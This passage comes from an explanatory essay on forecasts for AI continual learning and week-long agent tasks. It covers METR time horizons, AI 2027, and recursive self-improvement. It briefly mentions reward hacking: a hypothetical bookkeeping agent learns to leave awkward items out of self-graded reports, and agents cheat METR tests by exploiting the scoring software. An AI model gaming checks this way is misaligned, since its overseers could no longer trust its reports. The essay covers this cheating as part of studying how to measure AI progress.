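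He is more hopeful than Patel about the technical obstacle. He calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, a training algorithm he helped develop. But he is a founder describing his own company's approach, and it needs testing on large models. When Patel raised Sutton's view with Amodei, Amodei found the puzzle interesting but thought it probably didn't matter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's paraphrase in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

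Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a different design. In his series on brain-like AGI, he argues that roughly 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, starting from random connections. The other 10% is built in and supplies instincts and drives, such as the curiosity that gets a baby to explore. An AI built this way would learn in the same way throughout its life, with no separate training phase. Byrnes thinks people are much more likely than not to build one eventually. In his view, continual learning is part of the design, so trends in language models are of little use for predicting when it will arrive.

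If Byrnes is right, evolution explains less of people's quick learning than Amodei suspects, and a better learning method, which AI developers might find, explains more. Neuroscientists haven't settled the question.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Patel's June 2025 essay, both on X and in the comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He agreed with much of it, and his own median estimate for when AI's effects would become drastic was also about 2032. But he rejected the claim that reinforcement learning can't resemble human learning.

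His best guess is that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and then adjust. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. He thinks the brain may then do something like a reinforcement learning update. An AI could learn from comments and its own judgements in the same way, without anyone building an environment for each skill.

Greenblatt gives two reasons this currently works less well for AI. Models are less reliable at checking their own work, particularly once training rewards them for passing the check. For example, a bookkeeping agent that graded its own reports for clarity might learn to leave out the awkward items. Models also learn less from each attempt, partly because they are worse at working out what caused the result. He calls these differences more of degree than of kind, and says AI is improving at both.

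However, Patel estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. If a human editor learned a host's taste from 20 corrections and a model needed a thousand times as many, the model would take about 38 years at ten corrections a week. The token figures probably exaggerate the problem, since they describe learning everything, including language, from scratch. A trained model can pick up a preference much faster, as Patel found four paragraphs into his essay.

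Greenblatt expects developers to make up for poor sample efficiency in other ways, such as building many practice environments, using more compute where feedback is scarce, and training a skill once for use by many copies of a model. He thought ordinary retraining with a little reinforcement learning would already solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies hadn't made it easy to use. Trajectory, the start-up that retrains models on its customers' data, now sells something close to this. Its service helps less when a model has to learn one host's taste, because other customers' corrections don't apply.

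He also doubted that the inability to learn was the main obstacle in most work. Agents in June 2025 couldn't match what a software engineer could do in three hours, usually because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. They can now do much longer tasks, which weakens his argument, and missing knowledge of the job may hold them back more often.

Greenblatt ended by comparing the computing in a human lifetime of learning, which he put at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, with that in a training run, which he expected to reach 10²⁷ soon. If a developer had a method that learned as much from each experience as a person does, with the same amount of computing, one such training run could fit in about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. Greenblatt concludes that this method would produce vastly superhuman AI almost at once. He expects weaker methods to come first, which either learn less from each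 example or use more computing to do so, and he thinks AI will probably automate AI research before it matches the best human learners.

These figures suggest that humanlike learning is held back by the lack of a method, not by a shortage of computing power. The figures are uncertain, though. Over 30 years, 3 × 10²³ operations is about 3 × 10¹⁴ a second, and estimates of the brain's true rate differ by several powers of ten. If the true rate were a thousand times higher, one training run would cover only about three lifetimes. The comparison also leaves out evolution's contribution and doesn't show how soon anyone will find the method. Computing power alone wouldn't supply the experience to learn from, either. A simulator can provide some of it quickly, but an agent learning one host's taste still has to wait for him to react to the next episode.

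## The view that it comes in steps, sped up by AI doing AI research

If agents need a new method to learn on the job, when they gain that ability depends on how quickly someone finds one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, expects AI to do much of the work of finding it. He also expects the ability to arrive in stages, with a crude version first and better ones within months.

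Kokotajlo made the argument in June 2025, in a comment below Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. His median date was early 2028 for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task an AI company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Such a coder would speed up AI research, because much of that research consists of writing and running experiments. Research would speed up again once AI could do the rest of it too. An advance that seems likely to come in 2032, the year Patel had picked, would then arrive later in the same year as the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo gave flexible online learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028.

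The period from early 2028 to 2032 covers about four years of research at the ordinary pace. To fit that into the rest of 2028, AI would have to make research at least four times as fast on average. The coder would only have to help researchers test candidate methods quickly enough to find one that works, even if it wasn't a good learner itself.

### From weekly training to a memory without words

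*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) had already described the stages in a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In Kokotajlo's summary, the company fine-tunes its model (trains the finished model further on selected examples) every week and later every day, drawing more and more of the examples from real work. He expected a "janky" solution in early 2027 and more elegant ones by mid-year.

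The daily updates start in January 2027 with a model named Agent-2. Each day OpenBrain trains it on data that the previous day's version generated. The company also pays people to record themselves doing long tasks and keeps adding practice problems for reinforcement learning.

In March, OpenBrain changes how its model remembers. When a current model reasons at length, it has to write its thoughts down as text and read them back. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each token carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about as much as one of the thousands of numbers in the model's internal state. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, feeds the internal state straight back in and can pass on perhaps 1,000 times as much information. Its long-term memory stores lists of numbers instead of written notes. Some of these memory banks last for one task, and others are shared by all the agents that work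 for the same person or company or do the same type of job.

Building models this way makes training much less efficient, which gives AI companies a reason not to do it yet. When a model trains on an existing sentence, it can normally practise predicting every word at once, because the sentence supplies the input at each position. If each step also needs the internal state from the step before, the model has to go through the words one by one. The scenario's guess was that the gains would outweigh this loss of efficiency by April 2027.

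OpenBrain also gets better at training models on their own work, through *iterated distillation and amplification*. It has many copies of a model think about a problem for a long time, keeps the best answers, and trains a new model to reach them quickly. It then repeats the process with the new model. Developers have long used early versions of this method in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. In the scenario, the method spreads to other work once models can judge more subjective things, such as the quality of a finished product.

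In the scenario, AI takes longer still to learn as much from each example as a person does, and the gap does not narrow rapidly until October 2027. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, has explained that this data efficiency results from the faster research.

Daily training alone would be a limited form of the third step, improving from deployment feedback. Agent-2 stays inside the company and trains mostly on data from practice problems and AI research, so it doesn't directly help the bookkeeper's client. The shared memory banks are closer to what that client needs, because a firm could have its own memory bank.

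### Dates for coding and dates for learning

The AI Futures Project published three updates of its forecasts between April and November 2026, mostly about coding and research. In the April update, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project partly attributes the gap between their forecasts to different intuitions about where recent progress in coding agents leads.

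In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, brought their dates forward slightly and added a new way to estimate them. It starts from *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If uplift minus one keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo put uplift in August at 2 and the doubling time at five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount of uplift above 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. The inputs are uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, and METR thought its figures were too low. If uplift in August was 1.04,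 the same formula gives early 2030.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Until then, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%.

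| Milestone | What it concerns | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Coding | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland), April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would choose AI alone over the world's best human researchers without AI | AI research | Likely in 2027, November 2026 |
| Flexible online learning | Learning on the job | 50% by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), June 2025 |

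The only date for learning therefore comes from the oldest forecast. That date depended on a superhuman coder arriving in early 2028, so anyone who accepts Kokotajlo's argument and the November forecast should probably expect learning sooner too. This is an inference, and it is at least as uncertain as the research forecast.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the same group found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace its scenario predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. The scenario, published in April 2025, has daily updates starting 21 months later, in January 2027. At 75% of that pace, they would start after 28 months, in August 2027. This assumes that learning from use is delayed in the same proportion as quantities such as benchmark scores and computing power, and that assumption may well be wrong.

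### How much AI speeds up AI research

In *AI 2027*, AI makes the fictional company OpenBrain's research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and four times as fast in March. Real companies' figures are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but that AI cannot yet design and build its successor on its own.

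In July 2026 Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. The model also did not cross the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which is roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. By November METR estimated that Anthropic's pace was about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

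Both judgements could be right. Four-fifths of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which is below two. Lifland and colleagues nevertheless calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario's multipliers are not directly comparable because they exclude progress from greater computing power.

If AI research as a whole ran at 1.7 times its ordinary speed from November 2026 onwards, an advance due in mid-2032 would arrive in early 2030. For it to arrive by the end of 2028, research would have to average about 2.6 times its ordinary speed. AI's contribution would therefore have to keep growing to meet Kokotajlo's date, but not without limit.

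Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested a stricter condition. They asked when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human staff or computing power. In their model this happens if

(return to research) × (extra research effort from better models) × (better models from better algorithms) > 1.

They set the first term to about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort going into them had both roughly tripled each year. They measured models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and got a third term of about 6.5. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15% more productive.

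Only a crude check is available. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast. The sixteenth root of four is about 1.09, so that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as fast, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an exaggeration.

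They also think the return per point is rising, so a past average is a poor guide to next year. Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" in a July note for METR and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Watching the overall rate may not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which improvements can begin to compound before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast without compounding.

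The effect on continual learning depends heavily on which kind of research gets faster. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could become very good at raising benchmark scores but stay weaker at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new settings. If so, AI would improve quickly at coding and mathematics, while Patel's video editor would still need a better learning method. They add that the gap might close if an AI trying only to improve its test scores came across an algorithm that learns from few examples and updates a model's weights during deployment.

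Some evidence suggests that AI's research judgement is improving. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic compared human researchers' decisions with Claude's, and by April 2026 Claude's were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. In August Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, cited preliminary results in which Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing research directions, on tasks whose results can be checked. Learning from customers is awkward to test this way because their feedback comes slowly.

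Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a more general case against acceleration. It argues that models become central to AI development, but as companies add agents and computing power, more of the effort is repeated or lost, so progress looks closer to linear than exponential. Zvi Mowshowitz expects rapid progress, but he was also more cautious than the AI Futures group in November, putting the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

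### Nesov's order

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI on LessWrong, divides the problem differently and doesn't rely on AI doing the research. He expects very long context with little loss of quality to come first, probably in 2026 or 2027. An agent could then keep a large amount of earlier work available. But remembering that work wouldn't make it good at the job, so it would still have what he calls the "first day on the job" problem.

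Next, Nesov expects broader reinforcement learning before release. Models are now strongest where developers have built practice tasks by hand. He suggests training on something like next-word prediction instead. A model could reason about an ordinary document, guess how it continues, and earn a reward when the guess matches the text, so every document would become a practice task. The resulting models would have more even abilities but would still be worse than people at adapting to a particular job or developing deep skills that have no general use.

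Nesov puts those particulars last. He thinks that to learn them, an agent would need reinforcement learning aimed at the obscure things in its own job. He gives no date for this or for the broader training. His order is roughly the second of the four steps, then part of the fourth, then the third.

This is why he expects the first product that companies call "continual learning" to add only modest revenue. It would probably give agents longer memory without making them more skilled. A bookkeeping agent would remember the invoice rule and last quarter's ledger without its owner having to explain them again, but it would handle an unusual tax problem about as well as it did on its first day. Firms that hold back because agents never become experienced staff would still have that reason to hold back.

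Nesov also expects these first products to change only a small part of the model. A provider saves money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once, which it couldn't do if each user had their own full model. It can give each user an adapter perhaps a hundredth the size of the model, much as it already keeps a separate KV cache for each. He thinks a swarm of agents working for one user on the same problem could instead share a full set of changing weights, but that this use is too rare to come first.

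Nesov's order seems more useful than a single date, because a company could announce continual learning in 2027 and Patel could still be right that his editor has no replacement. Its weak point is the assumption that an agent can gain long memory without becoming more skilled. A capable model with enough past corrections in its context might get better at the job without any special training, as Amodei expects.

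### What a few safety researchers expect

Subramani and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers in 2026 and reported nine people's answers. Five gave their names: Nikola Jurkovic of METR, Alex Mallen and Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research, and Ryan Faulkner and Evgenii Opryshko, doctoral students at the University of Toronto. The other four were anonymous, and a tenth person asked the group not to publish any of their answers.

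Of the seven who estimated the chance of widespread continual learners within three years, five put it below 50%, and three of those below 30%. On each of the survey's three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. The group called the survey fairly low-effort. With only seven answers, the result would move by 14 percentage points if one person changed their mind.

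The comments explain some of the spread. One person who answered 40% would have said about 65% if the question had counted working prototypes, including those kept from wide use by cost, reliability or security. Another thought AI companies might be much closer than the question implied, since their internal agents may already share a lot through codebases and skill files. Four of the six who answered a related question thought the first "transformative" AI would more likely than not be a continual learner. The group defined transformative AI as AI able to do the tasks behind most full-time jobs, or over half of the world's wages. Someone can, without contradiction, expect continual learning to be essential for transformative AI and still think it is more than three years away.

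*Understanding AI Trajectories* (Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists eight indicators of progress drawn from published research, interviews and a workshop at the institute. One is continual learning after deployment. Others cover long tasks and work that is hard to check, where one sign of progress would be an AI winning an essay prize judged by humans. Most of the experts interviewed think scaling up language models will be enough, so the list may miss obstacles that people like Sutton or Byrnes would stress.

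AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* suggests tracking progress in learning on the job by watching for better use of long context, which tests such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval measure, and for models that adapt their own weights to new knowledge or examples. Researchers had shown such models in the laboratory by 2025, using a method called Self-Adapting Language Models, and AISI would count their spread to real applications as a leading indicator. Trajectory's automatic retraining on customers' data comes close, but its platform does the retraining, not the model itself.

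## How long a task agents can finish now, and when a week is reached

Of the four steps, only finishing a week-long task has a long series of measurements, most of them from METR. If METR's trend holds, the best agents will be able to finish a 40-hour software task about half the time by the end of 2026, and 80% of the time in 2027 or 2028. These dates depend on a small number of long test tasks, and internal OpenAI figures suggest that agents manage much shorter tasks in everyday research.

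### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For example, if two attempts take one hour and four hours, the length is the square root of one times four, or two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took when testing the task.

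The agent then attempts every task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, because an agent can sometimes pass by exploiting the scoring software instead of doing the work.

For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from almost certain success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

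p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task in human time, and k sets how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% time horizon of h ÷ 4^(1/k), which is always shorter.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time experts took on a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. The researchers thought agents struggled more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

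An agent may succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could therefore learn which jobs to hand over, but running the agent again would not help with the tasks it always failed.

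### From one hour to sixteen

In January 2026 METR re-estimated its time horizons with a larger set of 228 tasks. On that set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a 50% horizon of one hour. The horizon was two hours for OpenAI's o3, from spring 2025, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, from August 2025.

The table continues the series. The first three rows come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file, including a correction METR made in March. The last row gives METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR also evaluated in March.

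| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5–55) | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The 50% and 80% time horizons have risen at different rates. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon grew by only four minutes. With Mythos, the 80% horizon then more than doubled. Some of this is probably noise, but a headline figure can depend heavily on which success rate it uses.

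Putting Mythos's two figures into the formula gives a k of about 0.85 and a roughly 32% chance that it would finish a 40-hour task. So agents in March 2026 could have finished a week's work, but they would have failed about two times in three.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in May that a graph drawn at 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. He added that agents still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks at 80% or 95% success. The 80% figure is a better guide than the 50% figure to how much work to hand over without supervision. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

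### The date of a 40-hour task

If the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

months to go = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon).

METR measured a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, since 2019. The doubling time is 131 days, a little over four months, since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Four months is a reasonable value for a fast case and seven months for a slow one. The dates below count from the Mythos evaluation in March 2026.

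| Success rate on a 40-hour task | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, starting from 16 hours | 1.3 | 5 months: August 2026 | 9 months: December 2026 |
| 80%, starting from 3.1 hours | 3.7 | 15 months: June 2027 | 26 months: May 2028 |

The starting value is as uncertain as the doubling time. METR's interval for Mythos includes 40 hours, so the model may already have reached a 50% horizon of a 40-hour work week. If its true horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of the interval, it would need to double 2.2 times to reach a week, which would happen between December 2026 and the middle of 2027.

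Forecasts that use the same trend mostly fall near these dates. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that, if the trend held, AI systems could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. A four-month doubling time supports this, since agents would then complete two weeks' work at 80% success in about October 2027. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index of model ability to estimate that the most powerful models could already complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

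In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) expected even faster progress. In January, her median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In early March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that it would pass 100 hours by the end of the year if anyone could measure it. Cotra works at METR, and she meant software tasks like METR's. Getting from 16 hours in March to 100 in December would take a doubling every 3.4 months, which is only slightly faster than the fast case.

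The pace could speed up or slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of the January figures, estimates that growth has risen from threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold, but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning will by then take up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. Developers can multiply that spending quickly while it is a small part of their budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

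On the other hand, a fixed doubling time will give dates that are too late if the roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic that METR estimated in November carries over to time horizons. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily judge how far to adjust the dates.

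### Too few long tasks

Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. If people would finish those 26 in half the estimated time, METR has overstated the time horizons of the strongest models by roughly a factor of two, while the figures for older models would hardly change.

The strongest models also solve too many of the long tasks for METR to measure their limits well. METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so it needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours and found that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains that this is why METR could hardly put an upper limit on its estimate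 for Opus 4.6. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

METR agrees about the shortage. Its *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Changing the tasks also changes the estimates for models already measured. When METR moved to the larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new set is better, but these changes came from the choice of tasks, not from the models.

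How cheating is scored has an even larger effect. METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. That range spans 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of progress if each doubling takes four months. Because there are so few long tasks, reclassifying a handful of runs can change the estimate a lot.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues more broadly that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a very small, biased sample of its own peers. METR itself had listed several ways its tasks differ from real ones: software can score all the tasks, none involves working with other agents, and few require the agent to ration a scarce resource or penalize it for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

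That goes too far, because a measure can track progress well without converting neatly into working hours. But the objection does affect what "a week" means here. Because METR's human testers are new to each project, a 40-hour task on its scale might take an employee who knows the code only a few days.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in July 2026 METR proposed another way to measure long efforts, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal improvements. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Using interviews and an AI model's estimates, it estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run.

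GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The six models' expenditure horizons, the budgets above which people gave better value, ranged from $0 to $3,300. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys about 22 hours of human work. The contest is one narrow problem, and METR calls its estimate of human costs very uncertain, but the results suggest that agents gain less than people from continuing to work on an open-ended task, which is much of what a week-long job involves.

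*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest capability results, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

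### What happens in real research work

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes this as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced person days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

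"Under human direction" covers a lot of help, so this is further from finishing a week-long task than it sounds. KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé* reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A researcher often had to redirect the agent when it lacked context or had started from a bad hypothesis. An agent that needs help on most of the one-day tasks it completes is unlikely to finish many week-long ones alone.

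On 18 November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

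These figures allow a rough estimate of a time horizon inside OpenAI. The estimate assumes that a typical task takes 2.8 hours in the shorter group and 5.7 hours in the longer one, the midpoints of the two ranges on a doubling scale. A logistic curve through the two success rates then gives the following.

| Rough horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
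| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. But it started much lower, and at that rate it wouldn't reach 40 hours until around July 2028. The 80% horizon barely moved. The estimate is crude because fitting a curve to only two points leaves no data to check the fit, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data.

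In November, the technology writer Ramez Naam analysed the company data in more detail in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and reached a similar figure. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for researchers setting ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for tool errors. He calculates that estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicts.

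Part of this gap probably arises because METR and OpenAI measure human time differently. METR's times come from newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to staff who know its code. Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If METR's 50% horizon had kept doubling every four months after March, it would have reached about 54 hours by October, or 24 times the rough OpenAI figure. A tenfold difference in speed would explain most of that gap but still leave a factor of more than two.

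OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect changes in what researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). These changes could make progress look too fast if researchers learned to delegate the work agents are good at, or too slow if they delegated harder work as they came to trust the agents.

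Naam seems right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work. His claim that real progress is much slower than the benchmarks suggest is less well supported, because it relies on evidence from a few months at one company and on the 80% success level, where the estimates are weakest. Still, 2028 looks like a safer guess than 2026 for when an employer could give an agent a week's work and get it back finished.

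### Whether long projects are really shorter tasks

An agent may not need a horizon of several months to complete a project of that length. Cotra points out that longer human work is easier to divide among people. People can't usefully split a one-hour bug fix, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job such as writing a simple browser game has parts, but they keep affecting one another, so one person is probably fastest. For a month-long project, a team can write a design document and then build components such as the checkout page and the inventory panel in parallel. Projects that take years nearly always break down into milestones.

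If very few tasks are truly longer than two weeks, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. They could split the planning and the work among themselves, as Cursor's swarm did, if they collectively kept good enough records. Agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than a human team would tolerate.

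One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring a task's difficulty by how long it would take a large team rather than one person. A project that would take one engineer a year might take a team a couple of months. If this is right, a horizon measured in one person's time should start to grow faster than exponentially once agents can handle the pieces a team would divide among its members. The extrapolated dates above would then be too late.

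By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, even though the best measured horizon was about 12 hours. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than one would expect from that horizon. However, both projects were extremely well specified. The rules of C are already written down, and anyone can test a compiler by compiling a program and checking whether it runs correctly.

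Cotra doubts that the approach will work completely, because people on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that the task list doesn't capture. She suggests that dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needed this sense might be a two-month task, well beyond any measured horizon. In the bookkeeping case, a firm could give one agent its year-end bank records, another its unpaid invoices and a third its tax return. If the first agent found that a client had paid twice, the other two would need to know, but it would tell them only if it realised that the payment affected their work.

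Mistakes also accumulate. If a week's project consists of five one-day tasks and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each, it has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of completing all five. To have an 80% chance of finishing the project, it would need about a 96% chance of completing each task.

Checking each piece and retrying the failures could help a lot. If failures were independent, three attempts at each piece would raise the chance of finishing the whole project to about 96%. But GPT-5's failures were not independent. It failed every time on about a third of tasks near its horizon. If a third of all pieces were like that, only about 13% of five-piece projects would have none. The agent also has to know when a piece has failed. Tests can show within minutes that a program is broken, but a misclassified payment may go unnoticed until an audit.

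## Whether context windows and notes can hold a week of work

An agent that writes 50 tokens a second for seven days produces about 30 million tokens (50 × 86,400 seconds × 7). It would fill a million-token context window in under six hours, before counting the files it reads and the output of its tools.

Vladimir Nesov's estimate is much smaller because he counts only what an agent needs to remember about a job. He allows 30,000 tokens a day, which is about 22,000 words, or an hour and a half of reading. At that rate, 15 million tokens cover 500 days, and a million-token window holds more than a month.

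The agent in the first calculation writes 144 times as much each day as Nesov's record keeps. To fit its output into that record, it would have to discard more than 99% of it without losing what it will need later. A week of working memory therefore depends at least as much on choosing what to keep as on capacity. Nesov also thinks recall doesn't have to be exact. He compares it to a person who read a book a year ago and has kept the skills but not the words. That may be enough for learning a firm's general habits, but the agent would have to remember a rule about one client's invoices more or less word for word.

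### What a longer window costs

The memory problem that Amodei described to Patel comes from the KV cache, whose size is easy to work out:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

For every token, each layer of the model stores a *key*, which is used to calculate how relevant the token is to each later token, and a *value*, which holds the information it contributes to them. The 2 counts the key and the value. Each layer does several of these lookups in parallel, called heads, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head stores per key or value.

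Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion weights has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 2 bytes per value, a model with these dimensions stores 327,680 bytes of keys and values for each token, or about 328 GB for a million tokens. Its weights need only about 140 GB at the same precision, so one user with a full million-token window would use more than twice as much memory as the model itself.

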